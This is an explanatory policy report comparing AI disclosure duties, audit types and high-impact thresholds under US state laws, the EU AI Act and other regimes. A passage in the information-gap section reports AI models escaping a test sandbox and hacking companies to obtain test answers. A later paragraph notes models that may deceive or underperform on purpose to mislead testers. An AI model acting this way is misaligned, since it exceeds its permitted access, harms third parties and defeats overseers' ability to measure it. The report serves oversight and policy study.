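# Disclosure duties and mandatory technical audits for high-impact AI systems

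## What disclosure duties and technical audits are

Governments use disclosure duties and technical audits to regulate artificial intelligence. A disclosure duty is a legal duty to tell the public, users or a regulator specified things about an AI system. A technical audit is an examination of the system itself (its outputs, data, logs or internals) against stated criteria. Legislators aim both mainly at high-impact AI systems, which a law singles out for heavier duties because of their use, effects, capability or reach. These may include programs that rank job applicants and frontier models, which US state laws define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

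California and New York required the largest developers of such models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. (Developers build a model or system; deployers use it on or for people.) Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, and also required a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law firm Cooley (2026) reads this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. Whether an audit demonstrates that depends on what the auditor has to examine, and "audit" can refer to many kinds of examination.

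### The information gap

Both instruments respond to a gap in knowledge, because the company that builds a system knows far more about it than the people who must regulate it, buy it or live with its effects. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) describes this gap for frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The staff who carry out a framework know whether the company follows it. Customers, governments and rival developers often do not, and the same can be true of the company's own directors and senior managers. A regulator who questions the board may therefore be questioning people who also lack this information.

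In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) during a test, exploited an unknown software flaw and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain the answers. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had hacked three other companies some months before. A contractor had put a test environment online by mistake. Nobody had noticed at the time. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, conclude that no independent institution would have discovered these incidents if the companies had kept quiet. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, likewise writes that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. This seems right for the Anthropic intrusions but slightly too strong for the OpenAI case, since Hugging Face's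 security team had spotted suspicious activity on its own.

Disclosure duties cannot close part of the gap, because the company lacks the information too. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, cite US federal guidelines under which developers should outline a project's potential impacts, and doubt that developers can foresee them. They also say that experts disagree about how to explain a model's individual predictions. Sometimes somebody has to run a test before the company has anything to disclose.

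Under a disclosure duty, a company produces information for a recipient named by law. A regulator, plaintiff or whistleblower may check the information if they have the means, but quite possibly no one will. Verbal disclosure is when the company only describes in words what its system does or how it manages risk, without outside evidence. In an audit, an examiner gathers evidence and reaches a finding. The report usually goes to the company and, depending on the law, all or part of it also goes to the regulator and the public.

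Guha and colleagues explain why legislators tend to try disclosure first. An agency needs less expertise to demand information than to set technical standards, and lawmakers who disagree about whether a technology is harmful can still agree that the public should know about its use. But disclosure saves less expertise than it appears to, because finding misstatements and omissions takes auditing staff or internal whistleblowers. *AI System Evaluations* (2024), by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, takes a similar view that disclosures are valuable mainly insofar as they contribute to accountability, and that critical evaluation of the system is one way to achieve it.

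### From statement to system test

The table orders several arrangements by the evidence they provide, from a company's unsupported claims about its system at the top to direct evidence about the system at the bottom.

| Rung | Who produces the information | Who receives it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | The company | Anyone | Nobody in particular |
| Filed documents | The company | A regulator | The regulator, if it has the staff |
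| Certified statement | The company, over a signature | Regulators and buyers | The signatory, then perhaps a regulator |
| Compliance audit | An auditor, largely from company records | The company, often the regulator | The auditor, against the law or the company's policy |
| Adequacy assessment | An auditor, from records and risk evidence | The company, often the regulator | The auditor, against a level of acceptable risk |
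| System test | A tester, from the system's behavior | Whoever the terms of the test allow | The tester, against measured results |

A typical public statement is the transparency report, which a developer publishes when it releases a model and which contains only information the developer supplies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the report to give the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results.

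Under the same act, large developers must file a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models with the state's emergency management agency, by default every three months. The Illinois General Assembly exempted these summaries from freedom-of-information requests. Confidentiality may make a company more candid, but it also means that no one outside the company except the agency could spot a mistake.

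The European Union has a version of the certified statement. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), a system that the EU's AI Act classes as "high-risk" must carry a CE label, including a signed declaration of conformity, before it goes on the market. The signature makes somebody answerable for the claim, but it adds no evidence about the system.

A compliance audit examines whether a company did what the law or its own published policy requires. The Illinois audit is a compliance audit, and Homewood and colleagues report that Anthropic and the AI company G42 had already voluntarily committed to commissioning such reviews of their frameworks. The weakness of these audits is that a company can pass by following an undemanding framework it wrote itself.

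An adequacy assessment closes that loophole because the assessor judges whether the company's measures reduce the risk enough, whatever its policy says. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would give this job to licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs). US bills and California law use this term for auditors that a public body licenses or designates. Freedman and Hadfield, who support the bill, write that IVOs would evaluate whether frameworks "actually keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds". Someone then has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which a compliance audit does not require.

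MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an August 2026 pilot in which AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the run, then gave Google a confidential report. Neither side published a safety score, so the public learned how the test worked but nothing about how Gemini performed. An audit can therefore produce strong evidence about a system without making that evidence public.

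The rungs differ in the question the examiner has to answer, but in practice the evidence used for each overlaps. Homewood and colleagues list codebases and monitoring systems among the sources a compliance reviewer could consult, and someone assessing adequacy will often want test results.

A law that requires an "audit" may mean a compliance audit, an adequacy assessment or a system test. Guha and colleagues cite a definition from the engineering body IEEE, under which an auditor determines "the extent to which specified requirements are fulfilled", so the type of audit depends on the requirements. In Illinois they are the act's own duties to write, publish and follow a framework, so the auditor checks compliance. New York City's law on hiring software also requires an audit, but there the auditor measures the tool's outputs by calculating impact ratios, which compare how often it favors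 applicants of different sexes and ethnic groups. Researchers use the word just as loosely. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) applies it both to technology-oriented work, which examines a system's outputs for different inputs, and to process-oriented work, which examines whether a provider's quality management is adequate.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes more precise terms. It defines verification as confirming a specific claim, such as a figure for training compute, and evaluation as measuring or analyzing the properties of a system or an organization. It reserves "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous third-party work that includes both and relies on deep access to non-public information. The Illinois audit is narrower than that. Using the word "audit" loosely makes it easier to engage in audit-washing, or using a weak audit to make a system look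 examined when it was not. A company that has passed a compliance audit can truthfully advertise an independent audit, and its customers may well assume that somebody tested the model.

### Who examines, and when

In an internal audit, the company's own employees examine the system, preferably a team separate from the one that built it. Verma and colleagues credit such audits with helping developers improve a product before deployment, but outsiders rarely see the results and tend not to trust them. A customer may also audit a supplier, as when a government agency examines a tool it plans to buy. Guha and colleagues call this a second-party audit.

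A third-party auditor comes from outside the company that made or uses the system. Most proposals involve a contracted audit, in which the company hires and pays this auditor. Guha and colleagues borrow a test of independence from financial accounting, under which the auditor may receive no money from the company except the audit fee. On a stricter view, a fully independent examiner, such as a public inspector, takes no payment from the company. Academics and journalists who test a product on their own initiative can also meet that standard, but they usually get less access. According to Brundage and colleagues, company statements may draw on substantial insider access but lack credibility, while outside assessors may have no conflicts of interest but see too little to judge the risk.

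Auditors can also have ties to developers other than fees. When the evaluation organization METR investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, it used about $400,000 worth of free model access from OpenAI, according to a news item on Sen. Jerry McNerney's website. The model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the attack.

Timing changes what an examination can achieve. Before release, a company can still fix what the examiner finds. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-deployment testing by the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, identified safety issues that developers then addressed. But the time for testing can be short. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) also describes researchers sharing a single connection with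 strict usage caps. After release, an examiner can study how a system behaves with real users, but harm may have spread before anyone acts.

Companies also keep changing their models and the software around them, so Brundage and colleagues warn that an examination's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend combining periodic deep assessments with reviews after major changes and automated monitoring in between.

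Release is an awkward point at which to start legal duties for frontier models. One of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was still in testing, and the break-in happened during a safety test. Duties that began only at release would come too late for such an incident.

### What a statement can convey and a test cannot

Some facts are known only inside the company. A developer can state in its frontier AI framework at what level of capability it will add safeguards, but outsiders can't reliably learn its plans by prompting the model. An outsider who tested Anthropic's public models could have learned that they were able to hack, but not that they had already broken into three companies. Tests of public products also miss models that a developer uses only internally or offers only to selected customers, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

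Error rates are the reverse case. Mökander recounts a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that systems classifying people in photographs by gender were significantly more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women. A vendor could have called such a product accurate, which would have been true on average, without telling the buyer about this difference. Hidden behavior is even harder to detect. Brundage and colleagues expect more capable systems to be more likely to give deliberately deceptive outputs or underperform on purpose. A company cannot report behavior it has not noticed, and a model that underperforms in tests can also mislead an outside tester.

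Disclosure duties and audits also depend on each other. Verma and colleagues use "auditability" to mean the conditions that make outside scrutiny possible, including documentation, traceable data and access to logs. A duty to keep and hand over such records gives auditors evidence to examine, and a duty to publish claims gives them claims to check. NTIA said that any audit should, at a minimum, be able to validate claims about a system's performance and limitations and about the company's governance controls.

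### Where the instruments come from

The oldest model comes from finance. Mökander dates modern auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited financial statements. In the United States, regulators made audits mandatory for public companies after the stock market crash of 1929. Guha and colleagues stress how many institutions now support this system. One body sets standards for what companies report and another for how auditors check it, shareholders can sue over misstatements, and analysts interpret dense filings for ordinary investors, who can respond by selling. A job applicant rejected by a screening program has no analyst to interpret disclosures and no shares to sell in response. In the 1980s, financial auditors moved from checking past transactions against a baseline to assessing whether a company's processes controlled its risks.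 Lawmakers face much the same choice over whether AI audits should check compliance with set requirements or assess whether a company's safeguards are adequate.

The idea of examining a product before it is sold comes from product safety. In the EU, this examination is called a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the product meets legal requirements. Some assessments are carried out by the manufacturer and others by a notified body, an independent organization designated by a member state. Testing can also work when it is not mandatory. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* cites Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997 with the voluntary participation of manufacturers. Workplace safety auditing, which dates back to the factories of nineteenth-century Britain, contributed the practice of examining the organization as well as the machine.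 Mökander notes that auditors do this because most accidents with engineered systems come from flawed requirements or handling errors rather than failed components.

Algorithm audits by outside researchers grew out of field experiments that social scientists have run since the 1950s to detect discrimination. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that differed in the applicant's name. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. Buolamwini and Gebru applied the same logic to software. Researchers in this tradition often work as adversaries of the organizations they study and hope to provoke a reaction, whereas professional auditors, in Mökander's account, aim to produce comfort.

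## Deciding which systems count as high-impact

A legislature that wants to require disclosure or audits has to define which systems and companies the law covers. Existing laws and bills use five kinds of test: what people use the system for, how much it influences a decision, how much computing power its training took, how large the company is, and how many people use the service. Most laws combine several of these tests, and a company can be covered by one law but not another for the same product.

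### Listed uses

Under the EU's AI Act, a system is "high-risk" if its provider (roughly, the developer) intends it for one of the uses in Annex III. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*, a copy of the legal text, lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only specific uses within each area count. In employment, these include recruiting or selecting people, for example by filtering applications or placing targeted job advertisements, and making decisions about promotion or dismissal. In essential services, they include credit scoring but not detecting financial fraud.

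The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that the list is exhaustive and that a provider must classify a system by its intended purpose before selling it. A listed use stays on the list even if a human reviews the system's output, so a vendor cannot avoid the high-risk classification just by telling recruiters to check the software's rankings. The Commission also treats modules that jointly influence a decision as a single system, which stops vendors from splitting a high-risk tool into parts that look harmless.

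An AI system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a machine or a medical device, that an outside body must examine under existing EU law. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the text of an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, narrows this category. Systems that serve only convenience, performance optimization or quality control no longer count as safety components unless their failure would endanger health or safety. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, which now start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for products, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 6*. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026.

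The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of a larger bill, C-27, but left the criteria for "high-impact" systems to later regulations. Critics complained that members of Parliament were being asked to approve duties without knowing who would owe them. In late 2023 the responsible minister proposed writing seven classes of use into the bill, including employment, biometrics, health care, policing and the ranking of online content. The bill died in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended.

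South Korea did enact the category in its AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026. The act defines "high-impact AI" as AI that may significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights, and that operates in a listed area. The areas include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, loan screening, eligibility for public services and the assessment of schoolchildren. Under the act's enforcement decree, classification also depends on the severity and frequency of the risk to fundamental rights and the circumstances of the sector, so a hiring tool is not covered merely because hiring is on the list. The business assesses its own system first, but it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the result. This seems useful for drafters to copy, because a company that is unsure can get an answer from a public body before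 launch.

### Influence on a decision

A list of areas alone would cover the calendar software an employer uses to book interviews, so many legislators also ask how much the system's output influences the decision.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that processes personal data and is used "to materially influence a consequential decision". A consequential decision is one about a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation in education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. Decisions about prices and other terms also count if they are likely to limit access. An output materially influences a decision if it is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people.

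The White House budget office set a higher threshold in memorandum M-25-21, which has governed federal agencies' own use of AI since April 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" when its output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on areas such as civil rights, access to jobs or credit, health and safety, or critical infrastructure. A system can still be high-impact if a human oversees the decision. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, although an agency can document why a particular use is not.

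New York City's law on hiring software applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. California's privacy regulations are narrower. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the technology must "substantially replace" human decision-making, so a tool is out of scope if a reviewer understands its output, weighs it with other information and has the authority to change the decision.

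Suppose an employer gives a software score 20% of the weight in a hiring decision, references 30% and an interview 50%. Colorado's law covers the score if it affects who gets the job. Under M-25-21, the score would probably not count as a principal basis for the decision. New York City's rules would not cover it because the interview has more weight, and California's would not cover it if a person reviewed it conscientiously. In the EU, the weight hardly matters because a tool is high-risk if its purpose is to score applicants.

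Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It replaces a 2024 act on "high-risk" systems that never took effect and that had drawn a presidential executive order and a developer's lawsuit (Holland & Knight, 2026). The implementing rules, still an interim draft in late October 2026, contain a presumption of material influence. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked the state to narrow that presumption to the standard in the statute. The dispute matters because a company will usually know much better than the state how its staff use a score.

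### Compute, company size and number of users

Tests based on use work poorly for general-purpose models, since the developer cannot know everything people will do with them. Legislators have turned instead to the amount of computation in training. For most language models, a common approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 in the US state laws.

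The two thresholds also work differently. In the EU, a model that crosses 10^25 is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an archived copy of the law, defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The Illinois General Assembly's act sets a fixed cutoff, and its count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The model must also be trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks.

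Illinois then adds a test of company size. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only these developers must publish a frontier AI framework and pay for an audit. Smaller frontier developers must still provide transparency and incident reports.

The FRONTIER Act, the bill in Congress, also starts at 10^26 operations but sets thresholds for both revenue and spending. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a large frontier developer has gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending. A very large one has revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion. Both amounts include affiliates and cover the preceding 36 months. Large developers are subject to an annual compliance audit, and very large ones are also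 subject to ongoing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines rather than AI specifically, uses the number of users. Its heaviest duties, including a yearly independent audit, apply to services that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the Commission has designated them. Companies can dispute how users are counted. The fashion retailer Zalando argued that only customers who saw offers from outside sellers should count, which by its own estimate would have cut its total from 83 million to about 30 million. The EU's General Court rejected this argument in September 2025 because Zalando could not tell those customers apart from the rest.

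### Three companies under the same tests

The table shows how these rules apply to a mid-sized frontier developer, a small vendor of software that ranks job applicants, and a large developer that keeps a frontier model for its own staff.

| Rule | Developer with $300 million revenue, $2 billion AI spending and a model above 10^26 | Small hiring-software vendor | Frontier model used only inside a large developer |
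|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered once the model is on the EU market | High-risk, whatever the vendor's size | Probably outside while in research use |
| South Korea | High-impact only in a listed area | Covered if the effect on rights is significant | Probably outside |
| Colorado | Outside unless sold for consequential decisions | Covered, whatever its size | Outside unless it helps decide about people |
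| M-25-21 | Only where a federal agency uses it | Only where a federal agency uses it | Outside |
| Illinois | Reports, but no audit | Outside | Framework and audit, but no transparency report |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Compliance audit | Outside | Audit duties according to tier |
| Digital Services Act | Outside unless it runs a very large platform or search engine | Outside | Outside |

The developer in the first column does not need the Illinois audit because its revenue last year was below $500 million. If its $2 billion of spending fell within the past three years, it exceeds both lower limits in the FRONTIER Act and would need a compliance audit, but it is far from the upper tier. The Illinois result could change if a company with $250 million in revenue of its own controlled the developer, because their combined revenue would exceed $500 million. An investor without control would not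 count as an affiliate, however much it had invested.

For the vendor, what the product does matters more than company size. In examples on its website, the European Commission treats a tool that produces a "top 5 candidates" list as high-risk even though recruiters can override it. Software that only schedules interviews is exempt, as is software that organizes CVs into a searchable database or confirms a professional license against an official register. Colorado classes the vendor as a developer and the employer as a deployer, and both have duties. Zweifel-Keegan notes that Colorado has no size exemption and includes nonprofits, whereas California's rules cover only businesses that pass one of three thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million. The rules may therefore not cover a small employer in California that uses the same tool.

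Rules that take effect at release tend to miss models used only inside the company that built them. The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception. But "putting into service" includes a company's own use of an AI system, so the Act covers an employer that builds a screening tool for its own recruiters in the EU. It probably doesn't cover a coding model that a developer uses only to speed up its own research. Similarly, under Colorado's law, a company that builds a tool for internal purposes is not a "developer", but it is a deployer if it uses the tool to choose among job applicants.

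The duties begin earlier in Illinois, because a frontier developer is anyone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the auditor checks compliance with that duty. The transparency report is due only at deployment, and sharing the model with outsiders mainly for research or evaluation does not count as deployment.

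### How the tests fail

Defining high-impact systems by a list of uses encourages companies to classify their own systems as exempt. Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts a listed system if it meets any one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing or influencing them unless a human properly reviews the matter, or performs a preparatory task. The provider decides whether a condition applies. According to the European Commission, whether the system is dangerous is not assessed separately, and a system may qualify for the exemption "despite the fact that certain risks might remain". The exemption removes all the duties that come with high-risk status, so providers have a strong incentive to understate what their products do.

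The Act has some protection against this. A system that profiles people, meaning that it evaluates personal aspects such as performance or reliability, can never use the exemption, which excludes most software that scores applicants. The Commission also considers that sorting documents into "useful" and "less useful" is not a narrow procedural task. A provider that uses the exemption must write down its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The Omnibus kept both the exemption and the duty to document it.

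The register should make some abuse visible. If vendors of candidate-ranking tools repeatedly claim in it that their tools perform "preparatory" tasks, market surveillance authorities will know where to look. But a vendor that decides the list never covered its product will not register it, and an authority can find that vendor only by comparing the register with what companies sell. Influence tests have a similar weakness, and the evidence may be even harder to find. An employer can tell a regulator that a score was a minor factor, and only records of past decisions would show that recruiters almost never hired anyone with a low score.

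A fixed compute threshold can become both too broad and too narrow over time. As developers spend more on training, models well behind the best ones exceed the threshold, and the rule covers more companies than its drafters intended. Meanwhile, better methods let developers reach a given capability with less computation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a capability that took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 a little over two years later.

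DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, was an early sign that compute thresholds can miss capable models. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on it that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. A threshold no longer separates more dangerous models from less dangerous ones when models below it match models above it in dangerous-capability tests. The FRONTIER Act would let a new Commerce Department official raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending by rule, which would address excess coverage, but the Office of Rep. Trahan mentions no power to lower them. Without that power, Congress would have to lower the compute threshold itself to cover more efficient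 models.

Revenue measures a company's ability to pay for an audit and has little to do with the danger of its model. A startup with $40 million in sales and $3 billion from investors could train a model as capable as its largest rivals' and owe no audit in Illinois. It would also fall outside the FRONTIER Act's lower audit tier, which covers only companies that exceed both the revenue and the spending limits. The Illinois law could also exclude a model built only to design proteins or viruses, however much computation it used, because the model is not designed for general output. These gaps would likely come to light through a serious incident at a company that never had to be audited.

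Broad definitions catch trivial tools, so Colorado excludes a long list of tools, including calculators, spell-checkers, spam filters, databases and certain spreadsheets. Such exclusions can create loopholes. The Colorado General Assembly also excluded tools that an individual uses solely to summarize or organize information for human review, but a program that summarizes 500 applications and omits some candidates' relevant experience could change who gets an interview, even if it scores no one.

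A broad list of high-impact uses also makes the duties harder to write. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, points out that the acceptable level of accuracy varies greatly among the EU's high-risk uses, and suggests separate guidance for each area. Drafters who add a use to the list should therefore check whether the existing duties make sense for it.

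### Which test suits which harm

To address discrimination and error in decisions about individuals, a law should list the uses it covers and test how much a system influences the decision. A minimum company size works poorly here because a vendor with ten employees can screen applicants for hundreds of employers. Colorado's low threshold for influence seems preferable to California's higher one, since people often defer to a score even when the decision is nominally theirs. The lower threshold leads to more disputes about minor tools, but a body that gives rulings in advance, as in South Korea, could reduce them.

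For catastrophic risks, the test should be capability, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists. Compute is a reasonable substitute at the start of training because the developer knows how much it plans to use, and its financial records would almost certainly show a run of that size. A regulator should then be able to designate models below the compute threshold when tests show similar capabilities, as the European Commission can. These duties need to begin with training or internal use rather than at release. If lawmakers want to spare small companies, development spending is a better cutoff than revenue because a developer that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford an auditor even if it has no revenue.

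The number of users is a useful measure for harms that grow with the audience, such as the spread of manipulative content through a recommendation system, but it is a poor guide to the danger of a model that could help one person build a weapon.

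## Writing a disclosure duty

The drafter of a disclosure duty has to decide what covered companies must disclose, who receives it, when it is due, what companies may withhold, and what happens if a statement is false. California, New York and the EU have chosen differently. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

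Companies can rely on the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to demonstrate compliance with their mandatory duties under the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign the Code has to demonstrate compliance in some other way. The Act reserves a presumption of conformity for harmonized standards, although the Georgetown research center CSET writes that companies which follow the Code get one.

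### What the company must say

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework describing how it "approaches" ten topics. These include the capability thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and the risks of using its models internally. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same topics but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

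Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, thinks the change of verb may make no practical difference. That is probably right, but the words "in detail", which Gluck's comparison does not discuss, could matter more. A developer that writes that it protects model weights with "industry-standard controls proportionate to the risk" has arguably described an approach. A detailed description would have to name the controls, the staff who can copy the weights and the person who approves exceptions. New York's new AI office can adopt rules, so it could define how much detail is enough. In California, this is still an open question of implementation, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026).

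Neither state prescribes particular tests or says how good a developer's safeguards must be. An earlier RAISE bill had two stricter rules that the enacted version lacks. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that the earlier bill required protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm" if they worked, and barred release if the company's own tests showed an unreasonable risk.

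The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is much more specific about evidence. It requires a company to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report that justifies why the model's risks are acceptable and names the conditions under which that justification would fail. The report must include all relevant evaluation results and explain how staff ran and scored each test and what they did to get the model's best performance. It must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

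Companies seldom volunteer this kind of precision. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most other developers. A drafter who wants measurable commitments will probably have to require them. The EU Code requires companies that sort a risk into tiers to define those tiers in measurable terms and to include at least one that the current model has not reached.

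### Who receives the information

Legislators have created separate disclosure channels because a single public document can't serve every reader. A rejected job applicant has no use for a description of a model's architecture, and a company won't willingly publish the details of an unfixed security flaw.

| Channel | Main reader | What the reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | The public | Compare companies and look for broken commitments |
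| Transparency report | Customers and researchers | Decide whether to use the model, and test the claims |
| Summary of internal-use risks | A state agency | Ask questions and alert other agencies |
| Incident report | A regulator | Coordinate a response and look for patterns |
| Technical file | A regulator, on request | Check the evidence behind a claim |
| Notice to an affected person | An applicant, borrower or patient | Ask for an explanation, complain or challenge the decision |

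Members of the public can report a broken framework commitment, but they can't sue under these laws. New York rules out private lawsuits, and in California only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty.

State officials receive incident reports and confidential summaries of risks from internal use, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not specify how to analyze them (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026, *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*). The agencies must review the incident reports that developers submit, and they may pass incident reports to other parts of government. Neither act lets them stop a company from using a model on the basis of an alarming summary. A drafter could at least give the agency a deadline for reviewing each summary and the power to demand the assessment behind it.

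Technical files hold the evidence that is too long or too sensitive to publish. Article 11 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to prepare technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, including the system's design, training data, human oversight measures, accuracy metrics, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must keep the file for ten years and produce it when an authority asks. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of part of the Code, has a similar ten-year rule for records of the architecture, evaluations and safeguards of the most advanced general-purpose models.

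Reading these files takes skilled staff, and the experts who chaired the drafting of that chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

Companies that build products on someone else's model need information too, because they can't inspect the model but may have legal duties of their own. The Code's transparency chapter, published by the European Commission (2025), commits model providers to giving these companies relevant documentation.

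Notices to affected people can be short. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, deployers that use a listed system to make or assist decisions about people will have to tell those people. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can then ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. New York City's law on hiring software requires employers to give notice at least ten business days before using the tool and to say which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. Applicants then have time to ask for an alternative, although the employer doesn't have to grant one. The frontier laws don't require such notices, which makes sense because nobody can identify the victims of a catastrophe in advance.

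### When it is due

In California and New York, a transparency report is due by the time the developer deploys the model. The developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This seems to let a developer loosen a safeguard, release a model under the looser rule and publish the change four weeks later. A drafter can prevent this by requiring the developer to publish a change before it takes effect.

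California and New York have the same three-month default as Illinois for summaries of internal-use risks. A California developer can set another reasonable schedule by notifying the state, but a New York developer needs the office's agreement.

The EU Code also requires companies to submit the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must supply an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. Companies must generally update the reports for their most capable models every six months.

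Incident reports have the tightest deadlines. Illinois adopted New York's 72 hours, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| Regime | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York and Illinois | Facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred | 72 hours |
| All three states | Discovery of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
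| EU Code | Awareness that the model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

The event that starts the reporting period can matter as much as the period's length. A California developer might argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until its investigation ended. New York's wording makes that argument harder, because the 72 hours begin once the company knows enough to believe that an incident occurred, even if it has not reached a conclusion.

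A reporting deadline has no effect if the event falls outside the definition of a reportable incident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) draws a comparison with the US cyber-reporting law of 2022, which still lacked a settled definition four years later. The state definition of a "critical safety incident" covers unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone stole a leading model's weights, the developer would have no duty to report the theft until it led to such harm. Under the EU Code, the developer would have to report the theft within five days.

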